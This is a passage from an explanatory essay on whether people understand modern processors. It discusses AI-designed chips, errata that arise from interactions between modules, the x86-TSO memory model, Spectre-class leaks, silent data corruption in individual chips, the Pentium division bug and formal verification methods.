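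A processor needs far more suppliers than a pencil, so Read's claim holds for it too. But the claim is about how to make a thing, not how it works. Almost everyone understands that a pencil writes by rubbing graphite onto paper. Similarly, people have worked out the function of the 6502's circuits down to the transistor, yet no one could produce the chip alone from sand and ore. Read's argument therefore gives no reason to think that a processor is beyond one person's understanding.

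In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that many large programs were already incomprehensible. Teams had assembled them over many years, and by the time a program came into use, most of its original programmers had left or moved on to other work, so no individual or small team understood how it worked inside. He worried mainly about responsibility, because organisations were relying on programs whose results nobody could account for. He made an exception for programs that rested on a good theory of their subject, such as one that analysed chemical compounds.

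Weizenbaum's concern partly applies to processors. Engineers change jobs, and a new chip often reuses modules from earlier ones whose designers have left. But the programs that worried him had grown patch by patch, without a theory of what they should do. A processor has an instruction set that defines the right answer for nearly every instruction, so an engineer who inherits a puzzling adder at least knows that it is supposed to add.

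### Chips that AI systems design

Since 2025, AI systems have taken over much of logic designers' work, and some people have specified processors without writing any of the code. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) describes an early example in which an AI agent wrote a blueprint of a simple processor, turned it into code and tested the code, while a human architect helped debug it.

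A few months later, Krishna and colleagues' Design Conductor system did all the steps by itself. Its input was a 219-word document that specified a RISC-V core with a five-stage pipeline, a target speed of 1.6 GHz and an average of at most 1.5 ticks per instruction. Twelve hours later it had several versions with finished layouts, the best of which reached 1.48 GHz. The core is far simpler than a current commercial one, because it handles one instruction at a time in each stage, always in program order. No factory could produce it as it stands, since the layout uses ASAP7, a model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process intended for teaching and research.

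The agent worked much as a human team would. It wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then coded and tested each module. Next, it ran whole programs on a simulation of the core and compared the results with those of Spike, a RISC-V instruction set simulator. In one test, the third result should have gone to register 2, but the core wrote to register 5. The agent traced the fault to a jump instruction. The core had already fetched the instruction after the jump and executed it instead of discarding it. The agent recorded the cause and the fix in a report that any logic designer could follow.

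Verkor's engineers could explain the finished core quite well. They describe how the agent built complete versions with one-tick and two-tick delays after a taken branch, and found that the one-tick version could run fast enough even though it put more logic on the slowest path. They recognised that path as essentially the one in the original MIPS processor, a five-stage design that students still learn from. They could also explain the agent's mistakes. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would make the circuit faster, as if the lines ran one after another like software, and corrected itself only after seeing the timing reports. When the requirements document left out the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a core that was much slower on branches. Krishna and colleagues conclude that such systems still need experienced architects to guide them.

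The core was easier for people to understand than bigger designs are, because it was small and of a familiar kind, and its makers already knew how to design one. Krishna and colleagues report that the system also fixed faults in the code of an out-of-order processor with 13 pipeline stages, and that it had no particular difficulty with code bases of millions of lines. It can therefore work through more code than an engineer has time to read.

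In other projects, people have also worked only on the upper layers. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), the human set goals, proposed directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop, while the agents wrote and checked the code. *Redwood* (2026) reports on an accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI models. Two architects wrote a high-level specification, and an AI system generated everything below that level in under two weeks, including the tests, formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip. Peddie notes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that a small version already runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture, but that the project is still a prototype.

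Agents can also design the architecture itself. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that one such design, Frostbite, delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple in-order core in tests before manufacture. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose the 25 programs that the chip should run well, and the agents could use ten of them to tune their designs. The advantage on the other 15 was 3.83 times, which is good evidence that the design works beyond the programs used for tuning, but doesn't show that anyone can explain why it works.

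These projects change who understands a processor. In an ordinary project, at least one person wrote each module and could once explain it. If an AI system wrote the module, there may be no such person until somebody studies it. Synthesis programs created the same situation for gates and wires decades ago, and the industry got used to it, but engineers can check those gates against code that a person wrote and understood. When AI writes the code too, a person may have written only a specification of a few hundred words. MLSysBook's *What the Architect Owns*, part of a 2026 textbook, insists that every decision in such a process must still have an accountable human owner. However, an architect can take responsibility for a module because it passed its tests, without knowing how it works.

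Someone studying an AI-written processor can read the agents' Verilog code and documents and go through the design module by module. Other AI-designed chips offer much less to study. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) describes radio-frequency chips, the parts of a phone that send and receive signals, from Kaushik Sengupta's laboratory at Princeton. The AI there works without human templates and produces patterns of small squares that outperform human designs. Sengupta said in 2025 that people can't really understand these shapes. Engineers can simulate a layout and measure the chip's performance, but they have no list of modules to go through and no designer to ask.

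## Errors and side effects that cross module boundaries

An addition that comes straight after a multiplication can fail even when the adder and the multiplier both work. *A few CPU hardware bugs*, an engineer's blog post, describes such a fault in the IT81202, a small RISC-V chip that handles jobs such as running a laptop's keyboard and charging its battery. An instruction that changes certain registers may have no effect if it comes immediately after a multiplication. Testing each instruction separately would not reveal the fault, and putting one empty instruction between the two prevents it.

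Some famous processor errors, such as the one behind the Pentium's wrong divisions in 1994, lie inside a single module. The fault in the IT81202 comes from an interaction between two instructions, of the kind Simon called weak but not negligible. Larger processors have many more of these interactions, and their designers, programmers and buyers have missed some of them for years.

### Errata

Processor makers publish lists of errata, the cases in which a chip already on sale departs from its specification. *RemembERR* is a database built from the latest list for each of the first twelve generations of Intel's Core processors and for every AMD family from 2008 to 2022. These lists contained 2,563 entries, many of which described the same error. Merging the duplicates, by comparing titles and checking by hand, left 1,128 distinct errata, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD.

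An entry gives the conditions that trigger the error, the operating mode in which it appears and its effects. The wording varies widely, so the researchers defined 60 general categories, such as a change to a configuration register. After a program roughly sorted the errata, two researchers independently classified all of them. They agreed on more than 80 per cent at first and settled the rest in seven rounds of discussion, which took each of them about 30 hours.

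They found that 49 per cent of the errata need at least two different kinds of trigger. Tests that vary one condition at a time miss all of these, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Thirty kinds of condition, for example, form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, without counting differences in the exact tick on which each condition occurs.

The most common triggers were configuration changes, moves between power states, and throttling, in which the chip slows down to limit its power use. More than two thirds of the errata occur inside virtual machines, which let several customers share one computer as if each had their own, or in a special mode reserved for the computer's built-in software. These features affect many modules at once. Someone designing an adder has little reason to consider what happens if the core starts to enter a low-power state halfway through an unusual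 sequence of instructions.

The 49 per cent isn't a count of errors that cross module boundaries, however. Two triggers can act on the same module, and a single trigger, such as a change of power state, can disrupt several. The figure also depends on the makers' own descriptions, which are often vague. *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, a blog post by an engineer who had worked for a competitor, gives an example. Users found that Prime95, a program often used to stress-test computers, could lock up Intel's sixth-generation Core chips. Intel replied that this happened only "under certain complex workload conditions". An outsider can't tell from that reply whether Intel's engineers had found the cause.

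Some errors survived eleven generations of processors. Makers reuse modules, so an error that nobody removes can pass into the next chip. A maker may know about a rare error and decide that a fix isn't worth the cost or the risk, so an error's long survival doesn't show that engineers missed it. *RemembERR* also found that 35.9 per cent of Intel's errata and 28.1 per cent of AMD's had no suggested workaround.

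Newer chips have similar lists. AMD (2025) lists 66 errata for its EPYC 9004 server processors, 23 of which it added in November 2025, almost three years after the first public version of the list. AMD deletes errata from early revisions of the chip once it has resolved them, so it may have found more than 66. Several of the listed errata occur when events coincide in parts of the system that usually have little to do with each other. In the table, a thread is one stream of instructions, and each core can run two at once.

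| Circumstances | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Someone removes a device from one expansion port | An operation on a different port times out |
| Two threads share a core while a setting that restricts how they share branch predictions is off | The processor fetches the wrong instruction bytes |
| One thread loads new microcode while the core's other thread is halted | The system behaves unpredictably |
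| Two particular move instructions follow one another, with certain registers as their destination | Zeros replace the upper half of the result |

Many of the other entries are minor, such as a performance counter that counts too high. In another, the processor may record the wrong code for a fatal error, but only under a "highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions". AMD suggests no workaround and plans no fix. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processors, describes a similar error in AMD's earlier Zen 3 family. Under rare timing conditions, a debugger can miss a signal it relies on if a program writes data across the boundary between two 4-kilobyte blocks of memory.

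Errata can also affect people who never run the program that triggers them. The blog post on Intel's 2015 bugs describes one that let a virtual machine send the processor into an endless loop in its microcode. One customer of a cloud company could have stopped a machine that other customers were using.

### When the specification is unclear

An engineer can identify an erratum only if the specification settles what the processor should have done. For many years, the x86 manuals didn't settle this for memory shared by several cores.

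Suppose x and y are two numbers in memory, both 0 at the start. Core A writes 1 to x and then reads y. Core B writes 1 to y and then reads x. Can both cores read 0?

If the four operations happen one after another, the two cores can't both read 0. Six orders keep each core's write before its own read, and in all six at least one core reads 1. If A reads 0, its read came before B's write. A's write came before A's read, and B's read came after B's write, so B must read 1.

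On a real x86 processor, both cores can read 0. Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues (2010), in *x86-TSO*, explain this with store buffers. Writing to memory is slow, so a core puts each write in a queue, the store buffer, and carries on with its next instruction while the write waits. The surprising result can then come about as follows:

| Step | Event | x in memory | y in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core A puts "x = 1" in its buffer | 0 | 0 |
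| 2 | Core B puts "y = 1" in its buffer | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Core A reads y from memory and gets 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Core B reads x from memory and gets 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Both writes reach memory | 1 | 1 |

A core checks its own store buffer before it reads from memory, so a program that runs alone always sees its own latest writes. The delay in writing to memory matters only when another core reads the same data. An engineer could therefore know exactly how one core and its store buffer work and still write a program that fails on two cores. For example, programs on two cores might each set a flag to 1 and then check the other's flag before changing shared data. If both read 0 because the new values are still in the store buffers, both go ahead and may corrupt the data.

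An instruction set is supposed to spare programmers from having to investigate a chip's inner workings, but they sometimes couldn't tell from the manuals what was safe. In 1999, Linux developers exchanged 119 messages in 18 days about speeding up a spinlock, which makes other threads wait while one thread uses shared data. They wanted to release the lock with an ordinary write instead of a slower special instruction. According to Sewell and colleagues, the developers argued mostly about how Intel's chips worked inside, and seem to have settled the matter only with help from Intel's staff.

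In 2007 Intel published a more precise account, with eight principles and ten examples, and AMD published a similar one. Sewell's group translated both into mathematics and found that they allowed behavior that processors didn't seem to show. For example, if two cores each wrote to a different address, two other cores could disagree about which write came first. Nobody had observed this on a real chip, and some software for running Java programs apparently relied on it not happening.

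Intel's processors also did something that its principles ruled out. Paul Loewenstein supplied the counterexample in 2008. Again x and y start at 0. Core A writes 1 to x, then reads x and y. Core B writes 2 to y, then 2 to x. On an Intel Core 2 Duo, core A could read 1 from x and 0 from y, and x could end as 1. This happened because A read the 1 from its own store buffer, where its write to x was still waiting, and that write reached memory after B's write to x. Without the buffer, x would have ended as 2, because A read y before B changed it, and B wrote to x after that.

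Intel changed its manual in November 2008. The new wording allowed Loewenstein's result, but it also seemed to allow others that Sewell and colleagues had never observed and Intel presumably hadn't intended. AMD revised its own manual a year later. Sewell and colleagues concluded that the understanding programmers needed existed "only in folklore, not in clear public specifications".

They therefore wrote a specification themselves. Their model, x86-TSO, has one shared memory, a store buffer for each thread and a single lock for the whole memory. Its main rules are short:

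1. A thread reads its own newest buffered write to an address, or reads from memory if its buffer has none.
2. Writes leave a buffer in the order in which they entered it. They can do so at any time, except while another thread holds the lock.
3. A thread can get past a "memory fence" instruction only when its buffer is empty.
4. A thread must take the lock to run an instruction with the "lock" prefix, and must empty its buffer before it gives the lock back. No other thread can read memory in the meantime.

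The prefix in the last rule is the one that prevents lost additions when two cores add to the same number. The rules also settle the Linux question, since they make it safe to release the lock with an ordinary write. A thread that has finished with the shared data puts its changes in the buffer first, then the write that releases the lock. These writes leave the buffer in the same order, so no other thread can find the lock free while the data is still out of date.

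To check the model, Sewell and colleagues repeatedly ran small test programs on Intel and AMD machines, and the results agreed with it. One result that the model allows appeared only four times in 3.2 billion runs, so a programmer's never having seen something happen is weak evidence that it can't. They acknowledged that they didn't speak for the chip makers and that some existing or future x86 chip might not fit the model.

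x86-TSO contains no caches, branch predictors or out-of-order circuits. A programmer who learns its few rules can reason about shared memory more reliably than one who knows a lot about the circuits but has only the old manuals. So in this case people didn't need more knowledge of the modules. They needed an exact account of what the modules did together. Sewell and colleagues believed that, for ordinary memory, programs could observe nothing else about the microarchitecture except its effects on performance.

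### Spectre

The effects on performance turned out to matter for security. An instruction set doesn't specify how long an instruction takes, but programs can measure that time, and it can depend on what another program did earlier.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could use these differences to read secrets from other programs. The attacks exploit speculative execution. The processor saves a copy of its registers before it starts on a predicted path. If the prediction is wrong, it restores the registers but not the caches.

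Suppose a program checks that each requested item is inside a table before looking it up. The processor may predict that the check will succeed and start the lookup early. If the request is out of range, the processor may briefly read another part of the program's memory, which could contain a secret such as a password. Later instructions, also run before the check finishes, may use that value to choose which address to read next, and the processor copies the contents of that address into the cache. When the check fails, the processor cancels this work and no register contains the secret, but the cached copy remains. Reading that address is now faster than reading the others. Because the secret determined which address was cached, someone who can measure the difference can infer the secret.

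Every module met its specification. The branch predictor only has to be right often, because another circuit corrects the consequences when it is wrong, and that circuit restored the registers. The cache supplied correct data, faster the second time, as intended. The program was allowed to read its own memory. An engineer who compared each module with its interface would have found no error, because no interface specified what someone could learn from timing.

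Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on processors from Intel and AMD and on phone chips based on Arm's designs. Intel's Pentium Pro had already combined speculative and out-of-order execution in 1995, 22 years before the attacks became public in January 2018. Researchers had known for years that caches and branch predictors could leak information. Kocher and colleagues write that mistakes during speculation "were previously assumed not to have any security implications", because the processor reversed their results.

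A related attack, Meltdown, became public at the same time. It exploited Intel processors that could act on data from protected memory before enforcing the rule that barred the program from reading it. *Transient-Execution Attacks*, by one of Spectre's discoverers, describes the study of such attacks as an entirely new field that began in 2018.

Kocher and colleagues argued that a sound solution would need changes to instruction sets as well as to chips, so that hardware and software designers would agree on what a processor may leak. In the meantime, chip makers and programmers added defences, many of them against a version of the attack in which one program influences the processor's predictions for another, such as the operating system. The processor can label each prediction with its privilege level, or clear old predictions when it switches between programs.

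Researchers have kept finding gaps in these defences. In *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi studied how Intel's branch predictors keep privileged and unprivileged predictions apart. The predictor learns the outcomes of branches, but not necessarily in step with changes in privilege level. If the two happen in the wrong order, a prediction can be assigned to the wrong privilege level. They found problems of this kind in all recent Intel processors. The labels and the predictor could each work as intended in isolation, but the protection still failed because of the timing between them.

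Trujillo and Yan, in *TONTOU* (2026), found a different gap. Some defences make the predictor's stored information harmless and then assume that it stays harmless until the processor uses it. On recent AMD and Intel chips, an attacker can influence the predictor again in the short interval before that use. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past computer processor defenses* reports that chipmakers and operating system developers had spent years building such defences. Intel replied in a security notice, also titled *TONTOU* (2026), that the behaviour was related to cases its guidance already covered, that it had seen no complete real-world attack on its processors and that it planned no further guidance.

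Using a newer instruction set, RISC-V, doesn't avoid the problem. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers at the CISPA research centre and KU Leuven found all the major versions of Spectre on out-of-order RISC-V processors from two makers, SiFive and T-Head. On one processor, they read protected operating system memory at 338 bytes per second, or about a megabyte every 50 minutes. RISC-V is much simpler than x86, but the designers of these chips used the same methods to make them fast. Software defences for other instruction sets didn't carry over directly.

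Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports another attack from late September 2026, which the research group VUSec calls Branch Target Reuse. It exploits just-in-time compilers, which web browsers and other software use to translate a program into processor instructions while the program is running. The leak depends on how software and hardware work together, so an engineer who studied only the chip could miss it.

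### Chips that differ from their design

Errata and Spectre affect every chip with the same design. A single chip can also miscalculate because it differs physically from the others, and it may give no sign of the error. Engineers call such undetected errors silent data corruption.

Google and Meta drew wide attention to the problem in 2021. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. One core made the same mistake whenever it encrypted data and the reverse mistake whenever it decrypted. A test that encrypted and decrypted a message on that core would have passed, but any other core that decrypted its files got nonsense.

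In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit and colleagues at Meta traced some missing files to a single core. When it calculated 1.1<sup>53</sup> and dropped the fraction, it got 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1<sup>52</sup> right. The software used this kind of calculation to find a file's size before decompressing it, so when the result was 0, it treated the file as empty and left it out. The engineers started with missing database rows and had to work down through several layers of software before they suspected the arithmetic.

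Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, very roughly one in a thousand. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang et al., 2023) later reported 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000 among more than a million at Alibaba. The companies used different tests on different chips, so the lower figure doesn't show that processors had improved. *Silent Data Errors* (Singh, Chakravarty et al., 2023) describes the true rate as still unknown.

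Makers test every chip before they sell it, but some faults are hard to find. Singh and colleagues consider timing an important cause of these faults. No two transistors on a chip are exactly alike, so some gates are a little slower than others. Suppose a signal passes through 20 gates that should take 10 picoseconds each, and the clock allows 210 picoseconds. If every gate is 6 per cent slow, the signal takes 212 picoseconds and arrives too late. A test that looks for one very slow gate misses this fault, because each gate is only slightly slow. A processor has billions of possible paths, and the slowest path can differ between copies of the same design.

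Lower voltage makes this worse because it slows gates down, and the slowest transistors slow down the most. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment on Intel processors that had already passed the traditional tests. Newer tests, which check for defects inside the gates as well as between them, found another 4,300 faulty chips per million. Of these, 1,600 failed only near the lowest voltage the chip was supposed to work at. Such a chip could calculate correctly most of the time and then make an error when it lowered its voltage to save power.

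Error checks can miss such faults too. Many memories store a few extra bits with each piece of data, and a circuit uses them to detect and correct errors. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a program stores the value AA at address 3 and reads it back correctly. It then stores BB at address 0, but the wire that should select address 0 is broken. When the program tries to read address 0, the memory's output doesn't change, so the program gets AA again, together with the extra bits that belong to AA. The checking circuit finds that the two match and reports no error. It is working as intended, because its designers meant it to catch flipped bits rather than data from the wrong address.

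The connections between modules are a particular difficulty. Makers test a chip in blocks and test the connections separately, and Singh and colleagues report that the connections are getting harder to test as chips grow. A few hundred faulty chips per million may be acceptable to a customer with tens of thousands of machines. At 200 per million, there are about two faulty chips among 10,000 processors and about 200 among a million, and each can corrupt data for months before anyone suspects it.

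Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors had a much more visible physical problem. A later update to *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* quotes an early 2024 notice about crashes on these chips from RAD, whose compression software many games use. RAD believed that a combination of motherboard settings, high clock speeds and high power use was making the hardware fail, mainly in the 13900K and 14900K models. Only a small fraction of the chips failed. Some users got a message that their graphics card was out of memory, although the card was fine and the processor was causing the error.

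Intel gave its full explanation in September 2024, almost two years after the first of these chips went on sale and about seven months after the notice from RAD. It traced the instability to a circuit that distributes the clock signal within a core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit, which raised the minimum voltage the core needed to work reliably. Intel identified four situations that could cause the damage. One came from motherboard settings that exceeded Intel's power guidance, and the other three involved microcode, including code that requested too much voltage. To explain the crashes, someone had to understand the clock circuit, how transistors age, the microcode and the choices of other companies. Microcode updates could prevent further damage, but they couldn't repair a chip that had already aged.

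### Did anyone understand these chips?

One could conclude from these cases that nobody understood the processors. Intel published rules for shared memory that its own chips broke. For 22 years, the engineers who designed speculative processors and the academics who taught how they worked didn't see that cancelled instructions could reveal a password. If understanding a machine includes knowing what somebody could make it do, it is fair to say the whole profession lacked an important part of that understanding.

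But the same people could answer many other questions about these chips. They could work out the result of almost any program on a single core, and explain why it ran fast or slowly. Kocher and colleagues explained Spectre by combining facts about caches and branch predictors that other researchers had already published. They learned afterwards that Google's Project Zero had independently done some of the same work. Two groups would probably not have reached the same explanation if the processors had been incomprehensible. So people seem to have understood the chips well enough to answer some questions but not others.

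This description can become too generous, because almost any ignorance could pass as a question that nobody had asked yet. We can test it by looking at what happened once people did ask. For shared memory, a small group of researchers outside the companies that made the chips produced a few rules that agreed with all their tests, which supports the description. For Spectre, thousands of people have been asking since 2018 what speculation can leak, and they have designed defences to stop it. Rüegge and colleagues and Trujillo and Yan still found gaps in 2025 and 2026. Engineers know that a processor that never speculated would avoid these attacks, but despite years of asking, they can't yet say with confidence what a fast one will leak.

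Faults in individual chips are different again. An engineer may know the whole design of the adder and be able to explain exactly how a slow path produces a wrong sum, without knowing whether the processor in a particular server has such a path. More study of the design wouldn't help, because the fault isn't there. The engineer would have to test that chip at the voltage and temperature, and with the numbers, that would trigger the fault. Even a chip that passed could age and start to fail a year later.

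## How processors are checked when nobody can inspect the whole

A test can show that one chip is faulty, but makers also have to check the design that every copy shares. They do most of this work, called verification, before the first chip exists. Verification means showing by simulation, testing or proof that a design meets its specification.

Even a single adder has too many possible inputs to test them all. Two 64-bit numbers form 2<sup>128</sup> pairs, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) gives 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs for an instruction that combines two 80-bit floating-point numbers, which have digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation.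 These counts also leave out whatever else the processor is doing, and many errors appear only when particular instructions follow one another.

### Choosing what to test

Engineers therefore run a sample of cases on a simulation, which works out the chip's signals from the hardware description code. Kaivola and colleagues at Intel report that a simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock ticks per second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. At that speed, one computer would have needed at least 28 years to simulate one second of the chip's work. Even with a large server farm, all the simulation done before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of a real chip's running time.

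Intel's engineers also separately simulated each major module, called a cluster, which was faster and gave them more control over what happened. They compared the results of both kinds of simulation with a reference model, a separate program that computes what the specification requires. For the whole chip, the reference model carried out x86 instructions without imitating the microarchitecture.

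Engineers choose the cases by listing all the interesting situations they can think of, such as a wrong branch prediction just after a division, and then generating random inputs weighted towards those situations. They record which situations have occurred, and the share that has occurred is called the coverage. Kaivola and colleagues write that the engineers implicitly hope the inputs will also hit most of the situations they didn't think of. They consider the method very powerful, but progress towards any coverage goal becomes extremely slow at some point well below 100 per cent.

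Coverage measures can reveal gaps in a set of tests. Reid (2016), in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, describes a suite of more than 11,000 programs that Arm uses to test its 64-bit processors. Reid recorded which lines of the specification Arm's tests exercised and found that one floating-point test produced +0 but never −0, so the tests had skipped part of the rounding rules. But a coverage measure counts only situations that somebody has listed or written into a specification, and designers have no reason to list a situation they wrongly believe can't occur.

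### The Pentium's wrong divisions

Intel's designers made a mistake of this kind in the Pentium, which went on sale in 1993. To divide quickly, the chip worked out two bits of the answer at each step by looking up the next digit in a table. The digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the chip correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high, just as 29 can be written as three tens minus one. The table had 2,048 entries, selected by the first few bits of the divisor and the remainder. The designers filled some entries with 0 because they expected the chip never to use them. But the chip could reach five of these entries, which should have contained 2, and the next step could not correct an error that large.

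*Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) explains that the chip reached the five bad entries among the 2,048 only after an unlikely series of carries, in about one random division in 9 billion. Someone who tested a billion random divisions would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing the error.

Intel found the Pentium's division error in May 1994 and corrected the design without announcing it. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor who was studying prime numbers, noticed that three different Pentiums gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441, while his older computers got it right. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he wrote to magazines and colleagues. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, and at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince an engineer that they needed the accuracy. IBM, which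 had a competing processor, calculated that the error could affect customers every few days, and stopped selling Pentium computers. On 19 December Intel offered everyone a replacement. The recall cost $475 million.

People still disagree about the cause. Intel blamed a script that left out entries when it copied the table into the chip. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table late in the project, and that the testers had trusted a flawed proof that this was safe. Shirriff photographed the circuit under a microscope, reconstructed the table from its transistors and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. All 16 lie along one boundary of the table. Because of how the chip stored the remainder, the value used for the lookup could be up to 1/8 too low, so the designers had to shift some boundaries by 1/8 and leave others alone.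 They seem to have shifted one that they should have left. That mistake fits the pattern of missing entries better than a copying error would. Shirriff also doubts Colwell's account, partly because the circuit had eight unused rows that engineers short of space could have removed.

Intel's engineers corrected the table by putting 2 in all the unused entries as well as the missing ones. This also simplified the table, which now needed 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112. After the change, the division was right even if someone had been wrong about which of those entries the chip could reach.

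### Proof instead of trial

A proof can cover cases that nobody has time to test. The simple 64-bit adder shows how. In column i, let a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> be the two bits, c<sub>i</sub> the carry in, s<sub>i</sub> the sum bit and c<sub>i+1</sub> the carry out. Anyone can check from the eight-row truth table that

a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> + 2c<sub>i+1</sub>.

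Now multiply the equation for each column by that column's place value, 2<sup>i</sup>, and add up all 64 equations. The carry between any two neighbouring columns appears once on each side with the same value, so it cancels. If the first carry is 0, what remains is

A + B = S + 2<sup>64</sup>c<sub>64</sub>,

where A and B are the two numbers, S is the 64-bit result and c<sub>64</sub> is the carry out of the last column. Eight cases and some algebra have settled all 2<sup>128</sup>.

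Fast adders and dividers are less regular, so engineers use software to help prove them correct. Intel's main method is symbolic simulation. The program gives the circuit variables instead of 0s and 1s, and works out each signal as a formula. The carry out of a one-bit adder, for example, becomes "at least two of a, b and c are 1". If the formula for each output is equivalent to the one in the specification, a single run has verified the circuit for every input. The formulas can become too large for the computer's memory, so engineers sometimes have to split the problem. Kaivola and colleagues could verify most operations directly, but had to break multiplication into stages and division into repeated steps.

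Bar Kama and Kaivola write in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) that such proofs have been standard practice for two decades for the calculating parts of nearly all Intel Core processors. They date Intel's focus on proving arithmetic correct to the Pentium error.

### Proving one module at a time

No program can turn a whole modern processor into formulas at once, so engineers prove each module correct separately. But *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning* explains that a module often works correctly only if the neighbouring modules do too. For example, an adder can't produce the right sum at the right time if the control circuits send it the wrong numbers. Engineers therefore prove that each module meets its specification on the assumption that the others meet theirs, which sometimes makes the reasoning circular.

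*Open Systems in TLA* illustrates the problem with two simple modules, C and D. Each holds one number, which starts at 0, and at every tick each copies the other's number. Suppose each module is required to keep its number at 0. Each meets this requirement if the other does. Both do meet it, because both numbers start at 0 and the modules only ever copy those zeros.

Now suppose the promise for each module is instead that its number will be 1 at some point. C's promise again holds if D's does, because C will copy the 1 from D, and D's holds if C's does for the same reason. Both conditional proofs are correct, but the two numbers stay at 0 for ever, so neither promise holds. Real hardware can fail in this way if two modules each wait for the other to signal that it is ready.

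*Conjoining Specifications*, by Abadi and Lamport, gives a condition that rules out invalid circular reasoning. Each module's guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than its assumption, so if D's guarantee has held up to tick n, C's must hold up to tick n + 1. Both guarantees must also hold at the start. If a guarantee ever failed, there would be a first tick at which this happened. All the guarantees would have held up to the tick before, so by the condition they would also hold at this tick, which is a contradiction.

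The argument works for "always 0" because a module that violates this property does so at a definite tick. A module that must eventually reach 1 can fail to do so without there being a first tick at which it fails, since at every tick it could still reach 1 later. Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement a safety property and the second a liveness property. *A Logical View of Composition* notes that the simple rule for combining conditional proofs is unsound in general but sound for safety properties under some further conditions. Liveness properties need a more careful rule. McMillan gives one in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* and applies it to a method of out-of-order execution.

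Clocked circuits often satisfy the one-step condition because a register's new value depends on signals from the previous tick. If C and D were joined by wires without registers, each would depend on the other at the same instant. The wiring would then allow two 1s as well as two 0s, and the proof would fail.

### What Intel's proofs missed

For the Core i7, Intel relied on proof to check the whole cluster that carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of internal operation. Engineers still simulated the cluster early in the project, but they dropped coverage-driven testing entirely. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, for a total of about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues consider this effort comparable to that of an ordinary testing team, though slightly on the high side.

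Nobody had proved the assumptions about how the neighbouring clusters would behave, so the engineers turned each one into an automatic check that ran during simulations of the whole chip. They found many assumptions that needed correcting.

The proofs missed five errors. The first three in the table reached the first manufactured chips, and Intel had to fix them before the product was ready. Tests of the whole chip caught the other two before manufacture.

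| Error | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|
| The processor signalled an event incorrectly when it stored negative infinity that came straight from another unit | The specification left the outcome open |
| Two threads set the same mode at once, and the processor recorded one thread's value for both | Nobody had done the proof yet |
| Certain memory operations reported the wrong type of fault | The cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong |
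| A flag reported a loss of precision when there was none | The design and the specification both reused old material that lacked an intended change |
| Reading certain constants spoiled the result of the next comparison | Nobody had done the proof yet |

Three of the five errors came from wrong or incomplete specifications and two from unfinished work; none came from a faulty proof. Fewer errors reached the first chips from this cluster than from any other. That is good evidence for the method, although clusters differ in difficulty and the verification of this one built on years of earlier proofs.

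The wrong fault type shows a limit of modular proof. Proving that two modules meet their specifications guarantees only what follows from those specifications. Somebody still has to check that the specifications together ensure what the instruction set requires.

### Checking the whole pipeline, and then the manual

Arm checks for this more directly, by comparing what a whole pipeline does with what the instruction set specifies. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. For an addition, the destination register should end up holding the sum of the two source registers. A program called a model checker searches possible sequences of earlier instructions for one that makes the addition go wrong.

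In one unreleased processor, the model checker found that an instruction could take its input from the wrong place after a conditional instruction whose condition was false. The shortest sequence that revealed the error had five instructions, which had to use particular parts of two pipelines. An engineer would have needed to understand that processor in detail to write a test for the error, but the model checker found it in two minutes using about a dozen general properties. Reid and colleagues used the method on eight processors and found errors in all of them.

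This search covers sequences only up to a certain length, so it can find errors but can't prove there are none. To cover sequences of any length, engineers need invariants, which are facts about the processor that are true at the start and stay true after every tick. Reid and colleagues also left the floating-point and memory units to other methods, and kept track of what their own checks didn't cover.

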